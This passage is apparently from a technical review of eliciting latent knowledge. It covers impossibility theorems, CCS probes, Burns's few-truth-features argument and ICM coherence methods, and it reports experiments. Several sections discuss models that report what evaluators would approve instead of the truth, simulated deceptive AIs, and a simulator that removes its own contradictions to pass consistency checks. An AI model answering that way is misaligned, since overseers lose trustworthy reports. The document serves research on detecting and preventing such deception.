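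Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which neither kind of mistake occurs. The system's observations must determine Y with certainty, and the system must come close enough to the maximum reward under every change of circumstances. The theorem also assumes that the answer affects nothing in the environment except the reward, and that no single way of answering is best in all circumstances. For almost all environments of this kind, the system's best guess is then always correct, so honest answers and truthful answers are the same.

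The proof uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that if a system's reward is always within δ of the maximum, the errors in its probabilities are at most proportional to δ. The true value of Y has probability 1 given the observations, so once the system's error is below ½, it gives the true value a probability above ½, which makes that value its best guess.

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. A mistake is *learnable* if, given what the system observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose a piece of code has a 90% chance of being faulty, but any fault would be subtle, so the engineer who checks it has an 80% chance of approving it. Answering "correct" earns the reward 80% of the time and answering "faulty" 20%, so a system that maximizes reward will answer "correct" even though it believes the code is faulty.

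Theorem 5.2 removes the mistakes from training. Friedl and colleagues suppose that an engineer labels code snippets and gets every one right, but that later snippets contain faults too subtle for the engineer to detect. Two goals fit the training data equally well:

| | Training snippets | Later snippets with subtle faults |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's verdict | always right | "correct", which is wrong |
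| Goal 1: say what is true | full reward | "faulty" |
| Goal 2: say what the engineer would say | full reward | "correct" |

A system that pursues the second goal in all circumstances behaves optimally throughout training. The feedback is correct, but it does not distinguish the two goals. If the training strategy does not favor any particular system among those that are optimal in training, it may therefore produce this one.

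*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves less than its title suggests. The theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely that is. It applies to training on feedback about answers and requires indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, for all the developers know, training may produce either system. This premise already contains much of the conclusion, since the proof only has to show that a simulator is among the systems that are optimal in training.

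The theorems also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. The translator then doesn't have to learn a mapping between two sets of variables, so the problem of underdetermined feedback arises even when translation is trivial. The theorems therefore don't show whether translation is simpler than simulation.

### Whether coherence or simplicity favors the truth

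A coherence objective and a simplicity prior are both compatible with these theorems, because a coherence objective can work without an evaluator's feedback and a simplicity prior ranks systems that received the same feedback. But each helps only if it favors the translator over the simulator.

A simplicity prior favors either the translator, which answers honestly, or the simulator, which predicts human answers, depending on the AI. The translator may be shorter when the AI's concepts are close to human ones, and the simulator may be shorter when they are far apart or when the AI already contains a good model of people. Christiano's two-stage prior is meant to favor the translator even in the cases where the simulator is shorter, but Hubinger's attacks apply to it.

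A coherence objective favors honest answering over predicting human answers only where human answers are less coherent than true ones. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which each human answer looks reasonable but the pattern across many cases doesn't. The example covers only cases where the vault's controller takes some innocent-looking action. The AI has worked out that this action leads to tampering with the camera 49% of the time, while people think the chance is 1%. There is also a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief. The diamond therefore looks safe in about half of the cases.

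When people see a safe diamond, they consider tampering and a successful defense equally likely. The simulator therefore reports each in about 25% of cases but almost never reports both, although they would occur together in about 6% of cases if they were independent. The translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a successful defense in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as expected if they were independent. A penalty for unexplained negative correlations would therefore favor the translator.

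But the penalty wouldn't eliminate every false reporter. A modified simulator could look for such correlations and adjust its answers to remove them. It would have to identify where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the whole AI many times. Christiano and colleagues point out that a much smaller model might be enough. If a model twice the size of the human model could identify the errors, and the AI were a trillion times the size of the human model, cheating could still take far less computation than translating.

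Consistency checks can therefore make the simulator longer or slower without making it lose. In Christiano's illustration, the simulator is 9,000 bits shorter than the translator. If a simulator that removes its own contradictions needs 500 extra bits, it passes the checks and is still preferred. In general, if K(r) is the length of a rule r and every rule considered fits the data equally well, simplicity and consistency together single out the translator only if

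K(translator) < K(r), for every other rule r that passes the checks

No one has proved this inequality for an actual language model. Proving it would involve finding the shortest false rule that passes, which might be neither of the simulators described here. Burns and colleagues suggest that few features of a model behave like truth. If they are right, the proof would be easier because there would be fewer rules to compare.

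Even if the inequality holds, the labels it selects are the AI's beliefs, which match the true labeling only where the AI is right.

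## The argument that few features of a model look like truth

Comparing the true labeling with its rivals would be much easier if a model contained only a few features that behave like truth. Collin Burns, the CCS paper's lead author, argued in a 2022 companion blog post that this is probably the case. On his view, consistency only has to narrow the candidates to a short list, because a little further information is then enough to identify the truth.

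### Burns's argument

Neural networks learn features that help with their task, such as edges in pictures or the sentiment of a text. Many of these features correspond to directions in the network's activations, so a linear probe can read them. Burns and colleagues expect few of these features to pass a consistency test. For instance, a feature for the topic of a sentence is unlikely to take opposite values on the sentence and its negation, since both have the same topic.

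Burns applies this to a future model, "GPT-n", that has learned facts no person knows. It might represent both whether a statement is true and whether a person would think it is true. Constantly tracking whether Bill Gates would think the statement is true probably wouldn't help it predict text, unless the prompt mentioned him. Burns usually imagines two to eight truth-like features. Even 1,024 wouldn't worry him much, because ten bits of information are enough to pick out one of them.

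He suggests making the list by running a search like CCS repeatedly, each time looking for a consistent feature uncorrelated with the earlier ones. One could then choose from the list by asking questions that no person can answer. On these questions, a feature that tracks human opinion should give a probability near 50%, while one that tracks GPT-n's own belief should give a probability near 0% or 100%.

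The argument has three premises:

- The model represents whether a statement is true.
- It does so simply enough for a small probe to read.
- It represents few other features that pass the same consistency tests.

Burns himself has doubts about the first. Current models may represent only something like "what a human would say". A future model might also represent a fact without computing whether a given sentence about it is true, much as the game-playing program MuZero has concepts it doesn't connect to language. He gave a 75–80% chance that future models will represent truth much as current ones represent truth-like features, with most of that probability coming from cases where developers first adjust the prompt or the training.

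One reader of the post thought the argument depended mostly on its premise about simplicity. If a linear probe can extract the truth, honest answering is already simpler than almost any way of cheating, and ordinary training on labels would probably produce honest answers too.

### How many labelings a linear probe can express

A simple representation of truth singles it out only if few other labelings are as simple to read. For linear probes, we can count them. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many ways a flat boundary through the origin can divide N points in d dimensions into two labeled groups. If the points are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent, the number is

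2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d − 1)]

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. For 20 points in five dimensions this gives

2 × (1 + 19 + 171 + 969 + 3,876) = 10,072

out of 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible labelings, or about 1%.

The formula applies to CCS because each question contributes one point, the difference between its two activations, and the answer depends only on the sign of that difference along θ. A linear probe on five-dimensional activations can answer 20 questions in 10,072 ways.

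| Questions | Dimensions | Labelings a linear probe can express | Share of all labelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 10,072 | 1% |
| 20 | 10 | 524,288 | 50% |
| 20 | 19 or more | 1,048,574 | all but two |
| 600 | 100 | about 5 × 10^115 | about one in 10^65 |
| 600 | 599 or more | about 4 × 10^180 | all but two |

The two exceptions are "yes to everything" and "no to everything". CCS subtracts the mean from each group of activations, so the differences for all the questions add up to zero. Their positions along any direction also add up to zero, so they can't all be positive or all negative. With n questions and at least n − 1 dimensions, nothing else restricts the signs.

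A low CCS loss requires confident, opposite outputs for the two halves of each pair, not just the right sign. With at least 2n − 2 dimensions, a probe can produce such outputs for any mixture of yes and no labels. For example, if three questions are labelled yes, yes and no, the probe can place the "Yes" halves at 5, 5 and −10 and the "No" halves at −5, −5 and 10, with b = 0. Each group adds up to zero, as it must. The outputs are 0.993 and 0.007 for the first two pairs and more extreme for the third, so the average loss is about 0.00003. Scaling up all the positions brings the loss as close to zero as we like.

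These conditions are realistic. Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions from most datasets, and one of their models, GPT-J, has 4,096 dimensions. With a single wording of each question, 1,198 dimensions would be enough to give every mixed labeling a loss near zero. They usually trained on about nine wordings at once, which restricts the probe further, but not as much as training on nine times as many different questions would. The theorems that arbitrary labelings satisfy the CCS loss allowed any function as a probe, but at this size, requiring a linear probe rules out almost none of those labelings.

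They also found that CCS often does well with very few pairs, and took this as a sign that the truth is easy to find. But with eight pairs in a large model, 254 of the 256 labelings can have a loss near zero. The loss can't distinguish between these labelings, so something else, such as the salience of the truth, must explain why CCS does well.

A good fit is better evidence of a real pattern when the probe has fewer dimensions or must fit more questions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that its data varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. If we restrict a probe to 100 dimensions and use 600 questions, an arbitrary labeling has almost no chance of fitting, so a probe that fits has found a real pattern in the activations. But 5 × 10^115 labelings still fit, and adding questions lowers their share without lowering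 their number. Counting the labelings a probe can fit therefore cannot give Burns's short list of features that look like truth.

### Labelings that fit and features the model uses

Most of those labelings don't correspond to anything the model computes. Burns's argument is about the features a model uses, meaning features that it computes and that its later computations depend on. A model can compute only as many separate features as its parameters can specify, and no model has 2^4,096 features.

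Even a few features can produce many labelings. Suppose a model has a separate feature for each of 20 topics. Each feature is positive for true statements on its topic, negative for false ones, and zero for everything else. The sum of all 20 gives the true labeling, but reversing the signs of some features before adding them gives other sums that are just as consistent under negation. There are 2^20 such sums, about a million, and each is a single direction that a linear probe could read.

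A reader of Burns's post suggested that models might group facts by who believes them, such as claims that Democrats accept and Republicans reject. When truth became useful, a model could select the right combination of groups instead of building a new feature. The argument therefore works only if the search returns features that the model itself uses as units, rather than sums that only the probe computes, and the CCS loss doesn't distinguish the two.

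In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger looked for multiple truth-like directions. He trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, requiring each one's direction to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, accuracy fell only from 92% to 91% after the first round and declined slightly over all 20. Combinations of these directions often worked well too, so Roger concluded that identifying the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits.

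Burns replied that different directions may give the same answers. If every true statement lies at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1), each axis separates them perfectly. The axes are orthogonal, but they all give the same labeling, so they count as one feature when counting rivals.

The accuracies partly support Burns's argument. Two probes that are 92% and 91% accurate can disagree on at most 17% of questions. But people know the answers to all the questions in these datasets, so a probe for human opinion would be accurate on them too. The 20 probes could agree on these datasets and still disagree on questions that people get wrong.

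Roger also found that removing one direction, the difference between the average true and average false activations, reduced the accuracy of new probes to chance. Burns took this as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature. Other readers objected that simple linear algebra produces the same effect in many kinds of data, so it isn't strong evidence about language models.

Roger also warns about weak baselines and small samples. Untrained probes pointing in random directions averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because the scoring method lets the experimenter swap the labels. Trained probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2 on new questions, which is worse than always answering 0.4. He recommends more data or stronger limits on the probe.

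### The beliefs of simulated speakers

One critic of CCS expected language models to have hundreds of truth-like features because the models can imitate many kinds of people, from anarchists to mainstream liberals. The critic expected these features to disagree in complicated and overlapping ways.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a character called Alice, an anti-capitalist who always answers wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. About half of the probes they trained learned Alice's answers instead of the true ones. Her answers are especially hard to distinguish from the truth because the two agree on most topics. However, when the researchers tried to find mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, the probes were mostly inconsistent and inaccurate. They still expect the problem to grow, because a very capable model may simulate other capable AIs, including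 one almost identical to itself that is wrong about the point in question.

Burns's main answer is that a model able to simulate a speaker need not do so all the time. It may work out Alice's opinion only when the prompt mentions her, in which case a neutral prompt would remove her opinion from the list of features that look like truth. This answer depends on finding a neutral prompt, and the results of CCS vary with small changes in wording. Models might also group speakers instead of representing each one. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites an argument by Joshi and colleagues that models form clusters of truthful and untruthful personas.

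Another reply is that stricter tests could distinguish simulated beliefs from the model's own. A model probably uses less computation to remove contradictions from someone else's beliefs than from its own, so its own beliefs should do better on tests such as modus ponens. This is plausible for casual imitation, but less so for beliefs that the model simulates often and in detail.

A separate objection concerns Burns's test for telling human opinion from the model's belief. The test relies on the human simulator being unsure when people lack knowledge. In the vault example, people who trust the camera lack the crucial fact but are still confident. Burns replied that experimenters can choose test questions on which people clearly have no opinion. The objector agreed that this might work.

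The test would work if the list contained only those two features. But another feature could give the human answer wherever people have an opinion and the model's own answer everywhere else. Its answers to all the test questions would be confident, yet it would still classify the diamond as safe. It is unknown whether any model would use such a feature. The test also fails against a simulated AI, whose answers could be as confident as the model's.

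Burns has a rough idea for one case of this kind, a feature that represents what a deceptive AI would say. This feature disagrees with the model's belief exactly where the simulated AI lies. Burns guesses that the simulation has to represent when it is lying in order to lie. If so, the simulation's internal state should predict the disagreements better than the representation of the model's own belief does, and this difference would show which feature is the model's belief.

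Even ten bits may be hard to obtain. If 1,024 candidates disagreed about half the time, ten well-chosen labels could single one out. But no number of correct labels on easy questions can separate truth from human opinion.

### What interpretability research has found

Recent studies of models' activations have not found a single truth direction or a short list of belief systems. Ying and colleagues trained probes with correct labels on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on one kind usually worked on the others, but it did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all of these together worked on each of them.

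They then extracted five orthogonal directions that each worked on all their datasets. After removing shared directions, they found others that worked on one kind of truth but performed near chance on the rest. These resemble the single-topic features that a probe could combine with the wrong signs.

In the same study, shifting a smaller Llama model's activations along most of the specialized directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while shifting them along the general direction slightly decreased it. A probe may therefore detect a general truth direction that contributes little to the model's answers, although the effects were small and the test covered only factual questions.

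Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that truth directions also vary with the layer, the type of task and the instructions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites across 16 models.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures and measured how a truth probe scored false claims that those figures would have believed. On a scale where the model's typical falsehood scores 0 and its typical truth scores 1, fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on in-character answers raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. The direction that separated these claims from falsehoods the figure would have rejected was almost orthogonal to the truth direction. This suggests that ordinary role-play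 leaves a distinct truth feature in place. A deeper form of character training raised the scores by 0.12, so the separation between truth and what the character believes isn't guaranteed.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models stories in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. They found that the models use one set of directions to hold the color, whether believed or real, instead of keeping a separate store for beliefs. Other directions, active when the model reaches the question, select which of the two colors it reports. This supports Burns's view that a model need not maintain a permanent feature for every speaker. But it also means a question can bring up the beliefs of whichever character the prompt describes, so the list of truth-like features may depend on the prompt as well as the model.

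## Mutual predictability and the labelings that beat the truth on it

Even with a short list of truth-like features, we would need a way to choose among them. Wen and colleagues designed internal coherence maximization (ICM) for this problem, since many features besides truth can satisfy the consistency rule in CCS. ICM measures how well a pretrained model can predict each label in a set from all the others, without using the model's activations. If the labels follow a single concept that the model has learned, each one should be easy to predict. ICM finds the truth only if truth is the concept that makes the labels easiest to predict.

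### The score and the search

Let xᵢ be the i-th statement and ℓᵢ its label. The *mutual predictability* of a labeling is

M(ℓ) = Σᵢ log P(ℓᵢ given xᵢ and every other labeled statement)

where P comes from the pretrained model. To get one term of the sum, Wen and colleagues fill the prompt with the other statements and their labels, add xᵢ, and read off the probability that the model gives to ℓᵢ as the next word. M is zero if the model is certain of every label and negative otherwise. It isn't the log-probability of the labeling as a whole, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, the model predicts each label from later labels as well as earlier ones.

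The other part of the score, I(ℓ), counts pairs of labels that break a logical rule. For example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The full score is

U(ℓ) = α · M(ℓ) − I(ℓ)

where α sets the weight of predictability. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to 30 or 20 to speed up the search. Rules this simple leave an enormous number of labelings, so M has to do most of the choosing.

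Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two claims about cheating on a software test and writing correct code. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, four labelings remain. Two of them favor the honest option in one pair and the dishonest option in the other, so neither pair helps the model predict the other. That leaves the correct labeling and its flip. A method that looked only for a shared pattern couldn't choose between them, but the model's predictions also reflect the meanings of "harmless" and "True", which makes the correct labels more probable. ICM can therefore break the tie, which the CCS loss can't do. In one test on TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues started the search from labels that were all wrong, and accuracy dropped only moderately.

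The search begins with about eight randomly labeled examples. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an example, preferably one with logical links to examples that already have labels.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the current labels.
3. Repair broken rules by trying the permitted combinations for a conflicting pair and choosing the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the result if U has risen. If U has fallen, keep it only with some probability, which is lower for larger drops and later in the search.

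The search can return to examples it has already labeled, and so correct early mistakes. It usually takes two to four rounds per label.

### How an all-same labeling can win

Language models readily continue patterns, so if a prompt contains 99 statements that are all labeled "True", the model will probably predict "True" for the next one regardless of its content. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that giving every statement the same label can inflate M in this way.

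Suppose 100 claims form 50 pairs of the form "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The table compares five labelings, using invented probabilities, natural logarithms and α = 50. The published formula for I counts each conflicting pair twice, once in each order.

| Labeling | Probability of each label, given the others | M | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all true | 0.99 | −1.0 | 100 | −150 |
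| all false | 0.99 | −1.0 | 0 | −50 |
| follows some other clear feature | 0.95 | −5.1 | 0 | −256 |
| the truth | 0.85 | −16.3 | 0 | −813 |
| the flip of the truth | 0.60 | −51.1 | 0 | −2,554 |

The all-true labeling breaks a rule in every pair but still scores well above the truth. With α = 50, the 100-point penalty offsets only 2 units of M, and the gap in M is about 15. The truth would score higher only if α were below about 6.6. The penalty is larger when more statements conflict. If the 100 statements were instead ten different answers to each of ten math problems, the all-true labeling would lose 900 points, and the truth would score higher for any α below about 59.

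Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U still left many inconsistent labels, so they added the repair step. But in their published procedure, a repair takes effect only if it raises U. Starting from the all-true labeling in the table, changing one claim to false would lower the probability of its label from 0.99 to 0.01. This would subtract about 230 points from U and add only 2 for reduced inconsistency, so the search would reject the repair. The formulas alone therefore don't explain how ICM avoids this labeling. Perhaps the search never reaches similar labelings, because it starts from mixed labels and deals with conflicts as they arise.

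When the search ran without the logical rules on Alpaca, a dataset of user requests that each have two responses to compare, it almost always ended by giving every claim the same label. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, where removing the rules reduced accuracy only moderately. Mutual predictability by itself therefore fails the condition of unique preference on at least some datasets.

Earlier methods that learn from few labels have the same trivial solution. *Open-World Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) blocks it with a penalty that pulls the class proportions toward a chosen distribution, in practice an even one. A similar penalty would rule out both all-true and all-false here, but it requires an assumption about how many statements are true, which someone with unlabeled data may not know.

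### What rules out "all false"

A rule that two claims can't both be true still allows both to be false. In the table, the all-false labeling has the highest score, and it beats the truth for every positive α. In their example with four claims, Wen and colleagues treat the comparison rule as if it required exactly one claim in each pair to be true.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a blog post from January 2026, describe the rules in more detail. They worked with the same datasets and enforced a different rule on each type:

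- For comparisons, exactly one of two opposite claims is true. This excludes both all-true and all-false.
- For math problems, solutions with different answers can't both be true, and solutions with the same answer get the same label. All-false is still allowed.
- For TruthfulQA, the rule depends on the correct labels. Two answers to a question must get the same label if both are right or both are wrong, and opposite labels otherwise.

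According to Shrivastava and colleagues, Wen and colleagues also used this TruthfulQA rule. It excludes the all-false labeling whenever a question has both right and wrong answers in the data, but it does so by giving the search algorithm information that a label-free method shouldn't have. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues of their paper, gives a different rule, which is that two different answers to a question can't both be correct.

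The difference matters because the rule based on correct labels leaves just two labelings per question. If the model can identify one plainly wrong answer, the labels of all the others follow. Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. The dataset marks London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all as wrong. The rule then requires these four answers to be all true or all false, and since they contradict each other, the model can easily rule out "all true".

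Neither the rules nor the score excludes the all-false labeling of the math problems. ICM's accuracy on these problems shows that its search did not end at that labeling, but no theorem guarantees the same for another dataset.

### Performance on standard benchmarks

Wen and colleagues tested whether ICM's labels are as useful as correct ones. For the math problems (from GSM8K) and TruthfulQA, they used ICM to label 2,560 training examples, fine-tuned a Llama model on them and measured its accuracy on separate test examples. They did the same with correct labels and with labels from GPT-4o, a larger commercial model. The table also includes the blog-post experiment described earlier.

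| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to math problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Judging answers in TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Identifying the male author | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

ICM nearly matched correct labels on all three tasks. The blog-post result is the most relevant to the human simulator, because ICM could not have reached 80% by reproducing the judgments of people who were right only 60% of the time. The TruthfulQA result is weaker evidence because of the leak through the consistency rule.

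Wen and colleagues also tested whether other labels of similar accuracy would work as well as ICM's. They added random errors to correct labels until the accuracy matched. Models given ICM's labels as examples did substantially better than models given the randomly corrupted ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task more closely. If so, the remaining mistakes are probably systematic errors in that understanding, which a search for coherence is unlikely to correct.

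ICM also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Wen and colleagues used it to train reward models, which score a chatbot's responses. With Claude 4 Sonnet, a reward model trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average than one trained with ICM. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on human labels reached 66%.

### Simpler methods that do about as well

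High accuracy would be stronger evidence for ICM's objective if simpler methods without it did much worse. Shrivastava and colleagues tested several such methods. One puts a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt. Another, bootstrapping, uses the model's answers from one round as the labeled examples in the next. A third combines bootstrapping with logical rules. None of these computes mutual predictability, but bootstrapping may increase it indirectly because the model chooses new labels to fit existing ones.

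Examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between the model's accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correctly labeled ones, depending on the dataset. Bootstrapping with logical rules closed 83–100%. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within one percentage point of what correct labels achieved. Much of the improvement thus comes from showing the model what kind of task it faces.

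The blog-post result also looks less striking because Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% accuracy when they asked the model with no examples, close to the 78% they got with many correct labels. Wen and colleagues had reported about 65% with no examples. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that the prompts partly explain the difference, since the original ones ended in a stray space, which makes Llama models more likely to continue with a number than a word.

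Researchers who ran the published ICM code couldn't reproduce ICM's reported results. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65% and then drifted down to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. These figures don't show whether the objective or the search was at fault, and someone without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop the search.

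With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained around 10 percentage points, while the label-free methods gained less, gained nothing or fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large amounts of correct data teach the model something new, which elicitation can't do.

### The salience condition

Wen and colleagues state ICM's main limitation informally: it can't elicit a concept unless the concept is "salient" to the pretrained model. For the truth to be uniquely preferred, salience isn't enough. Among the labelings that obey the rules, the truth must also have the labels that the model can best predict from one another:

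M(ℓ*) > M(ℓ), for every other labeling ℓ that obeys the rules

A model may be very good at applying the concept of truth and still fail this condition if some other concept is easier for it to apply to the same statements.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) offers one way to make the idea more exact. It treats a model as having a prior over concepts, and the examples in a prompt shift weight toward the concepts that fit them. The paper proves that if the concept behind the examples is distinct enough from the others, the weight on the others goes to zero as the number of examples grows. This would favor true labels when the other labels are true, but the same reasoning applies to labels that follow any other sufficiently distinct concept.

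Suppose a model initially gives truth 99 times as much weight as political leaning. A hundred labels that follow political leaning would overwhelm this preference. If the model then predicts each of these labels with 95% confidence, but predicts each true label from the others with only 85% confidence, M is about −5 for the political labeling and −16 for the truth. The initial preference may steer a search that starts from eight labels, but it hardly affects the final scores. "Salient" can therefore describe the concept a model initially gives the most weight or the one it can apply with the most confidence, and these may favor different labelings.

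Wen and colleagues designed a task to show what happens when a concept is not salient to the model. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance with Llama 70B, as they expected, because mentioning the sun has no bearing on how the model judges poems.

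This is a counterexample to the claim that ICM recovers whatever labeling the experimenter has in mind. It is weaker evidence about whether ICM recovers the truth, because a model can't infer a stranger's private taste as it might infer a fact. It also doesn't show which condition failed. A model can easily check whether a poem mentions the sun, so a full set of sun labels might be very predictable once the model had seen enough of them. In that case the objective would favor the intended labeling, and the search would have failed to find it from a random start.

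Other experiments show how much depends on the prompt. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to label opinions instead of facts. They named a country or an American political affiliation in the prompt, had ICM answer survey questions as that group would, and used the answers as examples for predicting the group's views on other questions. With these examples, Llama 3.1 70B predicted the views of countries with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% when the examples showed each country's real majority answers. For Democrats, Republicans and Independents, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%.

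A set of survey questions thus has several labelings coherent enough for ICM to find, and the prompt determines which one ICM returns. However, the examples did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria, Russia or political Independents, and they made predictions for Brazil worse.

Mahbub and colleagues also replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate but less coherent ones, which reduced the model's accuracy by about eight percentage points on both surveys. So a model learns more from coherent labels even when they contain as many errors. This helps only if the labels follow the intended concept, because a coherent misconception might also be easier to learn than scattered mistakes.

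### Stress tests from February 2026

The benchmarks in these experiments favored label-free methods. Truth was probably the most salient feature, the training sets were roughly balanced between true and false, and nearly every statement had a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lack one or another of these properties. They tested CCS, PCA and several other methods, including a probe trained on easy labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. No method did well on every test. They used bootstrapping in place of ICM because it produces similarly accurate labels with much less compute, so their results apply to ICM only indirectly.

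#### Features more salient than truth

Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on comments from news sites, where the task was to label whether each comment was sexually explicit. Every label-free method except bootstrapping followed a comment's toxicity at least as closely as its explicitness. On the fact-checking statements, only the methods that combined many PCA directions avoided following political leaning. Bootstrapping failed there, so none of these methods passed both tests.

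The most likely explanation is that unique preference fails, meaning that the rival labeling fits the methods' criteria at least as well as the intended one. This isn't certain, because Canavan and colleagues compared accuracies, not scores. But several quite different methods arrived at the same unwanted feature, which would be unlikely if the only problem were how each one searched.

#### Unbalanced training sets

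Canavan and colleagues also used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malware. They trained each method on data in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, and measured how often it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one. Random guessing would score 0.5. With 99% or 100% safe data, no label-free method exceeded 0.75. Because it never used the unbalanced data, the probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 with Llama 70B, but it reached only 0.67 with Llama 8B.

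If every training example is safe, the condition that fails depends on the method. Shrivastava and colleagues' version of bootstrapping fills each prompt with equal numbers of true and false labels, so half of the labels in each prompt must be wrong and the method rules out the true labeling. Under ICM, the true labeling would score highest, but only because it gives every example the same label and the model continues that pattern. A model trained on those labels would learn nothing about how to recognize malware.

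If one sequence in a hundred is malicious, the score gives little incentive to label it correctly. Suppose that after seeing the other 99 labeled safe, the model assigns a 70% probability to the malicious one being safe. Labeling it safe adds log 0.7 ≈ −0.4 to M, while labeling it correctly adds log 0.3 ≈ −1.2. The correct label probably also makes the other 99 labels slightly less predictable. The all-safe labeling therefore scores higher than the true one, even though it misses the only malicious sequence.

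#### Questions without a clear answer

The last dataset mixed solutions to math problems with political value judgments, such as judgments about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give very high scores to correct solutions, very low scores to incorrect ones, and middling scores to value judgments. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the math problems. The figure would be close to 100% if all value judgments got the same middling score, and 50% if the scores for both kinds of statement had the same distribution. Every method trained without labels on these data stayed below 60%, even though some ranked the math solutions well.

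In a blog post about the same work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues add that bootstrapping classified all politically liberal answers as correct. Some of the other methods had only learned to distinguish math from politics.

This failure occurs because the value judgments violate the assumption that each statement is definitely true or false. Without that assumption, there is no true labeling of the whole set for an objective to select. But mutual predictability still rewards confident labels on the value judgments, and the consistent rule "liberal answers are correct" makes those labels easy to predict.

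Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combines many probes, in the hope that at least one tracks the truth, and the other uses easy labeled examples to exclude the wrong features. Both helped sometimes, but not reliably. They also warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people are most likely to use label-free methods where they have no correct labels to check against.

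## Coherence as short description under a pretrained model

Wen and colleagues supported ICM with experiments but gave no theorem about when its objective favors the truth. Qiu and colleagues have made the fullest attempt at a theory so far, released in January 2026 and later revised. They score a labeling by the joint probability the model assigns to all the labels. This score is close to mutual predictability, but it ties coherence to data compression and gives the model's initial expectations more influence over which labeling scores highest.

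### The probability of all the answers together

Suppose a model labels statements one at a time, and each prompt contains the statements and labels so far. The coherence of a labeling ℓ is

χ(ℓ) = Σᵢ log₂ P(ℓᵢ given the labels before it)

By the chain rule, the product of these conditional probabilities is P(ℓ), the joint probability of the whole labeling. So χ(ℓ) is log₂ P(ℓ), which is zero if the model assigns the labeling probability 1 and negative otherwise. The true labeling uniquely maximizes χ exactly when the model assigns it a higher joint probability than any other labeling.

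The most probable whole isn't always made of the most probable parts. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, people say which sauce they use on burgers and which on fries:

| | Mayonnaise on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Another sauce on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on fries | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Ketchup on fries | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Another sauce on fries | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

Mayonnaise is the least popular answer to each question, at 30% against 35% for each alternative, but "mayonnaise on both" is the most probable pair of answers. Its coherence is log₂ 0.3 ≈ −1.74, while every other possible pair has log₂ 0.175 ≈ −2.51. A method that chose the most popular answer to each question separately would not find this pair.

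In coding theory, an efficient code describes an outcome of probability P in about −log₂ P bits, so the mayonnaise pair takes about 1.74 bits and the others about 2.51. The most coherent labeling is therefore the one with the shortest description for someone who already has the model. A labeling that follows a rule the model has learned has a short description, because the model can predict the rest after a few labels. A labeling made by tossing coins usually takes about one bit per statement or more.

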